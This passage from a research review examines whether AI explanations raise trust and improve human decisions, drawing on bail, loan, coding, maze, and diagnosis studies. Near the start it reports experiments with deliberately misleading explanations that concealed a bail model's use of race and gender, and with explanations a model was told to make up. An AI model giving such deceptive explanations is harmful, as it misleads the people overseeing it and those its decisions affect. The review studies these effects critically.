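Each of 41 students saw either the classifier's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

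| What the students saw | Race and gender shown | Jail terms and missed court dates shown | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's real rules | Yes | No | 9% |
| Explanation with both | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with relevant facts only | No | Yes | 88% |

With only about ten students per group, the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 9% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. This was a direct test because the model stayed the same and only the explanation changed. Students seemed to approve of the model as long as the explanation didn't show race and gender, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In a small follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations, including how the model treated different races, and only one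 of them trusted it.

The experiment shows that misleading explanations can raise trust, but it did not measure their effect on accuracy because the students never made any bail decisions. Using the model might even have made the students' predictions more accurate. The explanations hid the model's discrimination, which scoring decisions for accuracy would not have revealed either.

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead, but explanations from language models can be unfaithful without anyone intending it. Sarkar (2024) argues that these texts are not explanations at all, because they don't reflect the process that produced the output. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) studied how such texts affect trust by asking 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from an AI assistant. Participants saw 11 styles of response. Some gave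 reasons before or after the headline, some gave reasons that the researchers had told the model to make up, and others gave none. Participants rated each response by itself, then ranked groups of responses by how much they trusted them.

In the rankings, people trusted responses with explanations more, and they trusted honest explanations more than made-up ones. In the separate ratings, these differences were not detectable (p = .60 for trust), and most people agreed that they trusted the assistant whichever response they saw. Rankings don't show how large a preference is, so if everyone trusted one response slightly more than another, the ranking would be unanimous even though the ratings looked identical. The ratings are probably the better guide to ordinary use, since people using an assistant usually see one response at a time.

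The rankings may also have exaggerated the benefit of explanations, because the response without one began with a claim to have thought carefully about the answer, and some participants said that such boasts made them distrustful. Nobody checked whether the supposedly honest explanations were faithful. Because there is no correct headline, the study can't show whether people who trusted an explanation made worse decisions.

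### One rating for many decisions

Whatever its psychological cause, a rise in trust need not improve decisions, because a trust rating covers a whole session while accuracy depends on which pieces of advice people accept. Suppose that a task has two possible answers and that the advice is right in a fraction *p* of cases. If an explanation raises the share of right advice that people accept by Δ*a* and the share of wrong advice that they accept by Δ*b*, accuracy changes by

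$$p\,\Delta a - (1-p)\,\Delta b.$$

A placebic sentence is the same whether the advice is right or wrong, so there is no reason to expect it to affect how often people follow right advice more than how often they follow wrong advice. If both rates rise by the same amount Δ, accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1)Δ, where *p* is the proportion of advice that is right. For a system that is right half of the time, like the one in the Eurovision experiment, this change is zero however much more people trust it.

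In the loan experiment, the advice was right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7). People who used the GPT-4 chat agreed with the advice 15 points more often than people who got advice alone. If this extra agreement had been spread evenly over right and wrong advice, their accuracy would have risen by (0.7 − 0.3) × 15, or six points. It rose by only one, because they accepted wrong advice about 23 points more often and right advice only about 11 points more often. The accuracy figures are too noisy to prove that they did worse than an even spread would have, but there is no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

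The trust scores in the same experiment show how the two effects can cancel out. Participants with higher general trust in the system corrected more of their wrong answers when its advice was right (r = .15), but kept fewer of their right answers when its advice was wrong (r = −.20). When participants had at first disagreed with the system, their trust was almost unrelated to whether they ended up right (r = .03). This can happen even when trust is well calibrated, because a user can know how reliable the system is overall without knowing which loans it got wrong.

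## Can people tell whether an AI system improved their own work?

Researchers often ask people whether they trust a system and also what it did for them, with items such as "The AI helped me", "I was faster" or "I did well". Answers to the second kind of item can be a poor guide to team performance, even though these items are about the work and not the system. In the fat-content experiment, most people found the ingredient lists more helpful, but they caught more of the system's errors with the example photographs.

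People have trouble telling how much an AI system helped them, because they often don't know how well they did with it and can't observe how well they would have done without it.

### A trial with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers believed about AI with how long their work took. The researchers belong to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years.

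Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The developers earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and logged their time on each task, including any changes reviewers requested. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

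| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' own forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but it had slowed them down. With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown would be 22 points away from what they believed. Their forecast was 43 points too optimistic, and their estimate after working with the tools was only four points closer to the truth.

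The measured times came from the developers' own logs, and their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with those times at about .6, both with AI and without it. They knew fairly well which tasks would be long, but they misjudged the difference that AI made. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, a developer who thinks AI saved her 20% must believe the task would have taken 149 minutes without it.

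The trial tested AI tools, so it is not evidence for or against explanations, but it is relevant because studies of explanations use the same kinds of questions about benefit. The slowdown also depended on the setting, since the developers knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues cite a 56% speed-up from AI assistance in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), where programmers had to write a simple web server, so people who said "I was faster" there would usually have been right.

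### How the measured effect has moved

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025 and is no longer current. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up, though the estimate for the returning developers is very different from the earlier slowdown.

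The researchers consider even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to log the time for each task.

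METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one. This assumes developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most, which is plausible when AI cuts a task from 20 hours to two, but less so when it saves little time.

Self-reports suggest much larger gains. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. An 18% saving in time is a speedup of only 1.2 times. The two groups did different work, and the experiment probably understates the effect, so we can't use the difference to measure how much the respondents exaggerated. But they reported smaller gains in the value of their work than in speed, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as building a dashboard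 that matters little to the project. Two of the questions about value should have produced roughly equivalent answers but didn't, which suggests that people had no firm idea what they would have achieved without AI.

METR has since studied a whole company, the AI developer Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It measures the company's progress, so it doesn't show whether individual employees can judge how much AI helps them.

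### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked people to judge how many questions they had answered correctly. In the first of two studies, 246 people solved 20 reasoning problems from the American law-school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone scored 13.7.

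It is tempting to conclude that AI makes people overconfident, and Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* makes that claim in its title. The second study, which had its own group without AI, doesn't support it:

| Problems right out of 20 | Actual | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

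People overestimated their scores by about four points whether or not they had used AI, even though the researchers had promised extra money for accurate estimates. The two groups' average estimates therefore differed by 3.5 points, almost the same as the real difference in their scores (3.6). The match may be partly luck, since the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only five of those with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. Still, average self-ratings can show a benefit if the study includes a group without AI and both groups misjudge themselves by the same amount.

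Individual ratings were much less informative. Among people who had AI, estimated and actual scores correlated at only .34, so the estimates accounted for about 12% of the variance in scores. People were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. Given a right and a wrong answer by the same person, that person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it.

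In the first study, people also estimated how they would have done without AI. Their answers imply that ChatGPT raised their scores by 4.9 points, but they scored only about 3.5 points higher than an earlier sample who did the same problems unaided. They overestimated the benefit but, unlike the developers, were right that there was one. Before they started, they had expected a gain of 4.3 points, so they too reported roughly what they had expected, though their expectation happened to be closer to the truth than the developers' was. Fernandes and colleagues also cite studies in which people overestimated the benefit of even a sham AI system.

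### Overrating oneself and ignoring good advice

People who misjudge their own ability may also misuse advice. In He and colleagues' logic-problem experiment, described earlier, participants solved problems in batches of six, giving their own answer first and then seeing advice that was right for four of the six. After each batch, they estimated how many of their final answers were right. Those who overestimated themselves relied too little on the advice. The obvious interpretation is that people who think they are good at logic see little reason to change their answers.

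The way the researchers measured overestimation may account for part of this result, though. They subtracted the number of right final answers from the person's estimate, and that number depends on whether she took the advice. Suppose two people each think they got four right. One accepts good advice and does get four right, while the other ignores it and gets two. Only the second counts as overestimating herself, and that is because she underrelied. Comparing people's estimates of their first answers with the accuracy of those answers would have avoided this problem.

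The tutorial that corrected people's self-estimates consisted of four problems. When people chose a wrong answer, it showed them the right one and explained why theirs was wrong. According to the abstract, people who had overestimated themselves then relied on the system more appropriately, but according to the introduction, the improvement was limited and not statistically significant. Highlighting the phrases that had most influenced the AI system's answer did not improve people's self-estimates or their reliance on the system.

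Researchers had already compared confidence with performance. He et al. cite an early example by Green and Chen (2019), who checked people's confidence in their risk assessments against how well they had done.

### Why the judgements go wrong

People can't see what would have happened without the AI system. A developer does each task once, so she can only compare it with other tasks, which differ in length. In the first METR trial, each developer completed about eight tasks with AI and seven without. If the times varied with a standard deviation of half their average, the difference between a developer's two averages would have a standard deviation of about 26% of the average time from chance alone. That would easily hide a 19% slowdown, even if she remembered every task perfectly. The researchers could detect the slowdown only by combining the results of all 16 developers and adjusting for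 how hard the tasks were.

People also often get no feedback on their errors. Whatever leads someone to a wrong answer on a reasoning problem usually also makes her think the answer is right. A dermatologist who mistakes a melanoma for a mole may not find out for months, if at all. When she rates how well she did with an AI system's help, she can't take into account the errors she doesn't know about.

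Finally, people mistake ease for quality. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work. Polish is misleading too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's without having become more competent. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students may therefore give high ratings to the features of an AI tutor that make them learn less.

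The same confusion could explain the developers' mistake. When they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing the output, waiting or idling. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have remembered easier work as faster work. This explanation is a guess, and Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study "does not fully speak to" why the developers' beliefs differed from the measurements.

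People may also be right that AI helped them with one thing, such as solving practice problems, and fail to notice that it harmed another, such as learning maths. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study in which students did 48% better at maths with ChatGPT, but 17% worse than a control group in exams. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not recognize that their performance had dropped in an exam without it.

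### When self-assessment should work better

People should judge the benefit of an AI system more accurately when they soon learn whether each answer was right, and when they repeatedly do similar tasks with and without the system. The developers' forecasts of task length were informative, probably because they had finished many such tasks and seen how long each took. They had no comparable experience of the difference AI made.

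People need fewer comparisons to detect a larger effect. With times as variable as in the example above, a developer would need to do about 55 tasks with AI and 55 without to clearly distinguish a 19% difference from chance. If AI cut a job from 20 hours to two, she would notice after one or two tasks.

The logic tutorial taught people about their own ability, but to judge advice they also need to know how good the system is. Feedback about the system can mislead them, however. In the hotel-review training described earlier, He and colleagues found that people who saw the system's weaknesses early came to underestimate it.

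Learning that people generally overrate the benefits of AI may help, but it is hard to know how far to correct. In METR's survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR suspects that its staff answered more accurately because they knew about the earlier trial, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected.

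## Do explanations improve team performance when performance is measured?

People can't reliably tell how much an AI system helped them, so researchers have to score the decisions people make. Researchers can then compare people who get AI advice with explanations to people who get no AI help, or to people who get the same advice without explanations. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanations.

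People with AI help can do much better than people working alone even if the explanations do nothing. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time. Someone who took the system's answer in two cases out of three and guessed at random in the rest would also score about 75%.

Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people working without AI, with AI predictions, and with AI predictions plus explanations. AI predictions tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. People could somewhat tell right predictions from wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change how well they did so.

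The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study trusted the system more when it explained its diagnoses, but according to a reanalysis in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), explained advice did not make them more accurate than advice alone. The later experiment with 76 dermatologists found a gain of only 2.8 points, so the benefit of explanations for dermatologists seems to be small at best. The reanalysis also tested a method that combines independent judgements from people and the AI system instead of having the AI advise people. This method beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and raised accuracy by three points for the dermatologists.

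### An AI system no better than its users

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier results with the weakness that Fok and Weld pointed out. In these results, advice with explanations improved people's performance, but the system alone would have done better still. Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which people and the system were about equally accurate, to give them more chance to correct each other's mistakes.

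Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 law-school admission questions. In pilot studies, unaided people got 87% right on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law-school questions. The AI system got 84% right on each kind of review and 65% on the law-school questions.

About 100 people took part in each condition of each task. One group worked alone. A second saw the system's answer and a figure for its confidence. The other groups also saw explanations, which came in three designs:

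- The first explained only the answer that the system recommended. For reviews, it highlighted the words that had most influenced the system.
- The second also gave the case for the runner-up answer, for example by highlighting the negative words in a review that the system had classified as positive.
- The third, which the researchers called adaptive, explained only the recommended answer when the system was confident, and both answers when it was not.

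Software generated most of the highlights, but one researcher also selected convincing phrases by hand to test whether better explanations would help more. The law-school explanations were short written arguments that the researchers adapted from a test-preparation book or wrote themselves.

Participants had reasons to pay attention. In the review tasks, they earned five cents for each right answer and a bonus for getting more than 90% right. They could not earn the bonus by copying the system, which was right 84% of the time. They also found out after each review whether they had answered correctly.

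On all three tasks, people who saw the advice and the confidence figure did better than unaided people or the system alone. For beer reviews, they got 89% right, compared with 82% for unaided people in the main experiment. People who also saw highlights for the recommended answer got 88% right. No explanation design, including the adaptive design and the hand-picked phrases, significantly improved accuracy on any task over showing just the advice and confidence figure.

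For beer reviews, the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a tiny benefit from the highlights. A rough calculation from the reported figures puts their effect between a loss of about 2.5 points and a gain of about half a point. The comparison was also demanding, because the baseline advice included a confidence figure, which already gives people some idea of which answers to doubt. Explanations might have looked better against advice without one.

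Explanations of the recommended answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, for both the beer reviews and the law-school questions. The system was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If people had accepted both right and wrong advice five percentage points more often, their overall accuracy would have risen by about 3.4 points, which is well outside the range above. Acceptance must therefore have risen very little, or risen more for wrong advice than for right advice.

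One reason may be that the highlights showed evidence for only one answer. If a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, someone who sees the praise highlighted may stop reading there. When the system also highlighted evidence for the other answer, people were less likely to follow wrong advice, but they also benefited less from correct advice. With the adaptive design, people agreed with the system less when its confidence was low, but they then had to find the right answer themselves. They also still had to catch any mistakes the system made with high confidence.

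Few participants seem to have used the explanations to look for errors. In a sample of participants' own accounts of how they had worked, 42% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% described checking the system's reasoning. Another 9% said they used them to read faster, a benefit that a study of accuracy alone would miss.

The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong, people who saw highlights did about five points better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the system's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

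A larger share of participants rated the AI system's help as useful when they saw adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases than when they saw only its confidence, but accuracy did not improve on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, the shares were 70% and 57%. The gap was 16 points for book reviews and 18 for law-school questions. These comparisons were not planned in advance.

### What the meta-analyses add

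*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The seven-point gain from advice and confidence on beer reviews would be a *g* of about 1.

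On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or the AI system alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). If scores varied as much as they did for beer reviews, people with AI help would score about five points higher than people alone and about two points lower than the better of the two. The gain may be an overestimate, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing a gain over people alone were more likely to be published.

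| | *g* compared with the better of person and AI alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Results were significantly better for creating content, such as text or images, than for choosing among options. But only 34 of the 370 results were about creating content, and their average gain was not significantly different from zero. Nearly all the experiments on explanations in this reference involve choosing among options.

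It mattered more whether the person or the AI system was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for two tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time in both. People were right about 55% of hotel reviews alone and 69% with AI help, so they would have done better to follow the system every time. With photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help, which was better than either the people or the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system.

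In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, whether a study included explanations made no significant difference to the results. They conclude that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations. This evidence is weaker than Bansal and colleagues' experiment because the meta-analysis compares studies that used explanations with other studies that did not, and these may also have differed in their tasks, participants and systems. Such differences could hide a real effect of explanations or create a false one.

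*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which showed that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve performance over predictions alone.

The newest meta-analysis appears to favour explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI help again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, studies in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

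But this result doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gains. If researchers tended to study explanations with more accurate systems, for example, the gains would be larger even if nobody read the explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks.

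### Mazes in which people could check the answer

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which explanations did help people reject wrong advice. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants also saw the system's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

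Vasconcelos and colleagues expected people to weigh the effort of checking a suggestion against the benefit of getting the answer right. The highlighted path saves little work in an easy maze, where people can find the exit themselves, but tracing it takes much less effort than solving a hard maze.

The results partly fit this prediction. The highlights did not detectably change overreliance in easy (10 by 10 squares) or medium (25 by 25) mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect in the medium ones. In hard mazes (50 by 50), people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the highlighted path. They also chose the right exit more often, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

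They then varied how much effort checking took. Another 170 people got the path as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right", and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They overrelied more than people who saw highlights, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only three.

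In another experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they solved, and they overrelied less when the bonus was larger. The suggestions were wrong about a quarter of the time, so checking every suggestion perfectly was worth about a quarter of the bonus per maze. At the study's basic rate of pay, people would earn that amount in less than a second for the small bonus and in more than half a minute for the large one. The highlights again reduced overreliance, which makes the original result more convincing.

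The framework could explain some of the earlier failures. In Bansal and colleagues' law-school task, reading and judging the written argument may have taken as much effort as answering the question. Judging the ingredients in a photograph of a meal may likewise take as much effort as estimating its fat content directly.

However, the maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, and the researchers paired every wrong suggestion with a visibly impossible path. A heat map of a skin lesion can't prove that the lesion is a melanoma, and it may look reasonable even when the diagnosis is wrong.

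### Does an explanation have to let people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their view, being easy to understand or describing the system's reasoning accurately isn't enough. They also think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the system gives. The results from the hard mazes fit this argument well. So do the failures of highlighted words, because highlights show what influenced a classifier but not whether its answer is right.

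Some cases fit this argument less well. In the medium mazes, for example, people could verify the answer, but the highlighted paths did not detectably reduce overreliance. A designer therefore can't expect an explanation to help just because people could use it to check the answer. The argument could still hold if being able to verify the answer is necessary but not sufficient.

The difference between beer and book reviews is harder to explain. The highlights worked the same way in both tasks and gave people about the same chance to verify the answer, yet they made people worse at catching errors in one task and better in the other. People's experience with the system's earlier mistakes may have mattered more here than what they could verify.

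Explanations seem to have helped in two other experiments, although participants could not verify the answer. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, highlighted words probably made people slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but no set of words proves that a review is fake. The 76 dermatologists could check whether an image showed the pattern named in an explanation, but would have needed a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis.

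Fok and Weld could reply that these explanations allowed partial verification, since a missing pattern is a reason to doubt the diagnosis. That seems right, but the argument becomes harder to test if any useful clue counts as partial verification, because every successful explanation will then fit. The argument makes a clearer prediction if researchers judge before the experiment how well people could use the explanation to check the answer.

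### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so their explanations could be more persuasive than highlighted words without being easier to check. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. All participants saw GPT-4o's predictions. One group got no explanations, while the others got explanations that the model had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

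Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read them. The model was right about 70% of the time, somewhat more often for incomes than for students.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on the model more and get fewer answers right, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44). People who saw neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Extremely persuasive explanations had no significant effect on reliance, possibly because some used exaggerated or manipulative language that put people off.

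An exploratory analysis suggests why more reliance did not lead to more right answers. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more, although people in every group still followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. People who saw extremely persuasive explanations also took longer to answer, even though the timer started only once the full text had appeared.

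This experiment provides weaker evidence against a benefit than the beer reviews do. With 80 people per explanation style, each making 20 decisions, chance could easily shift the difference between two groups by about three points, so the experiment could have missed a gain as large as the one in the study of 76 dermatologists. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much the predictions helped.

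Marusich and colleagues also gave the same prompts to models newer than GPT-4o. The predictions and explanations were similar enough that they would not expect substantially different results. But they did not test the newer explanations on people, and each participant saw only one fixed explanation per case. People who can ask a chatbot follow-up questions might find more errors, though participants who used the GPT-4 chat in He and colleagues' loan experiment did not.

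A different kind of explanation might still work better, either overall or for some people. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed data from 242 people who assessed loan or job applications with AI advice. Some saw how each detail about the applicant affected the prediction, while others saw a general summary of how the model worked, such as its rules.

When the AI was right, people who saw the details of the individual case were right more often (p = .03). Cau and Spano present this as a gain in accuracy, but with only two possible answers, it means only that people accepted correct advice more often. The paper reports how often they accepted wrong advice only for cases in which the system displayed low confidence.

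In those cases, the effect seemed to depend on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy demanding mental work. People low in this trait accepted less of the wrong advice with case-specific explanations than with the other kind (11% against 28%), while people high in it accepted more (24% against 17%). This pattern comes from only 133 decisions, so a few different answers could have changed it. The percentages also don't match the paper's statistical model, which implies acceptance rates of 62% to 81% for job applications, though the direction of the effects is the same. Since everyone in the analysis saw an explanation, the results can't show whether either kind was better than none.

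### What separates the successes from the failures

For an explanation to expose errors, it has to look wrong more often when the advice is wrong than when it is right. We can calculate how much more often for a task with two possible answers. Suppose that the system is right in a fraction *p* of cases, and that a user accepts its advice unless the explanation puts her off. If she rejects a share *h* of the wrong advice and a share *f* of the right advice, her accuracy differs from the system's by

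$$(1-p)h - pf.$$

A dermatologist who accepts or rejects a system's advice does better than the system alone only if *h*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *h* is the share of wrong advice she rejects, *f* is the share of right advice she rejects, and *p* is the share of the system's advice that is right. If the system is right 80% of the time, she must be more than four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Suppose the explanations lead her to reject 60% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice in 100 cases. She corrects 12 errors and introduces eight, so she gets four more cases right than the system alone. If she rejects only 30% of the wrong advice, she corrects six errors and still introduces eight, so she gets two fewer cases right.

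In the fat-content experiment, the system was right 75% of the time, so people could outscore it only if they rejected wrong advice at more than three times the rate they rejected right advice. With example photographs, the ratio was 2.9, and people scored just below the system. The highlighted paths in the maze experiments could in principle support a far higher ratio, because wrong paths always crossed a wall and right ones never did. With the GPT-4 chat in the loan experiment, people rejected wrong advice less often than right advice.

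The ratio depends on the user as well as the explanation. An expert can notice that a named pattern is missing from a skin image, but a layperson may not know what the pattern looks like. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but in the medium mazes this did not lead people to check more of the suggestions. An explanation therefore has to point to something that differs between right and wrong advice, that the user can recognize, and that takes little enough effort to check.

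The more accurate an AI system is, the harder it is for people to improve on its advice. If a system is right 95% of the time, users must be more than 19 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice to do better than the system alone. An explanation that helps people outperform one system could make them do worse than a more accurate one, if they keep rejecting advice just as readily.

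## What must a study include to support a claim about team performance?

The comparisons a study needs depend on what the researchers want to claim. To show that explanations improve decisions, they must randomly assign people to receive the same advice with or without explanations. To show complementary performance, they must also measure how well the person and the system each do alone on the same cases.

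*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of a study that lacked a necessary comparison. Lundberg and colleagues asked five anesthesiologists to predict from recorded surgical data which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. The doctors did better with an AI system that explained its predictions than with no system. But nobody saw the predictions without explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

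| Claim | Conditions needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations make people follow advice more | Advice with and without explanations | How often people accept right advice, and how often they accept wrong advice |
| Explanations improve decisions | Advice with and without explanations | Final decisions, scored against the right answers |
| The content of the explanations matters | The same two, plus meaningless explanations | Real explanations against meaningless ones |
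| AI help improves decisions | Person alone, person with AI | Final decisions |
| The team beats its members | Person alone, AI alone, person with AI | The team against whichever member is better |
| Explanations let the team beat its members | Person alone, AI alone, advice with and without explanations | The team with explanations against the better member and against the team without them |
| Users know when to let the system act | System always acts, system never acts, user decides | Results under each policy |

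Researchers can randomly assign explanations to people or to cases. If each person sees explanations for a random half of the cases, the study needs fewer participants, because each person serves as their own comparison. But what people learn from an explanation may carry over to later cases without one. For example, a user who has seen the system mistake churros for fries may be more suspicious of its advice for the rest of the session.

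### The task, the users and the advice

Participants should make the real decision, because a proxy task can change how they use an explanation. In the fat-content experiment, using a proxy task reversed which explanations people trusted more.

Participants should also be the people who will use the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that the rate of following incorrect AI advice was 3.9% among cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 9.0% among the general public. Experience also matters within a profession. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists of all experience levels were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most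 experienced 46%. An explanation that exposes errors could therefore help novices more than experts, and a study of novices could overstate its value to a hospital with experienced staff.

The advice should include mistakes the real system makes, along with the explanations it gives for them. If researchers invent the mistakes, they may make them too easy or too hard to spot. In the maze experiment, every wrong path visibly went through a wall, but a diagnostic system may highlight the right part of an image and still give the wrong diagnosis.

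Participants also need a reason to get the answers right. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers. Of the 88 that described what they paid, 47 combined a base payment with a bonus, and most of the others paid only a fixed amount. A worker on a fixed fee earns the most per hour by finishing quickly, so she may ignore an explanation that a doctor would read. A bonus for accuracy helps, but it usually treats all errors alike, whereas a doctor would worry more about some errors than others.

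A study should give participants the same feedback that users will get in practice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams in a quiz tournament saw answers from two AI systems. When the systems disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right answer rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. A short experiment without feedback would have missed this improvement. But a study that tells dermatologists the right diagnosis after every image may overestimate how well they would do in a clinic, where they wait for biopsy results.

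Researchers should record how long each decision takes, since explanations take time to read. Without this record, they can't tell whether a small gain in accuracy is worth the extra time, or whether users would have made the same gain by working more slowly without explanations.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting data. It prevents researchers from measuring many outcomes, such as trust, agreement, switching and accuracy, and then building the paper around whichever was significant. With ten independent measures and no real effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers can also specify in advance the smallest difference that would matter. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), in which participants bid for the use of an AI tool, set this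 margin at five cents for two of its hypotheses, based partly on pilot data.

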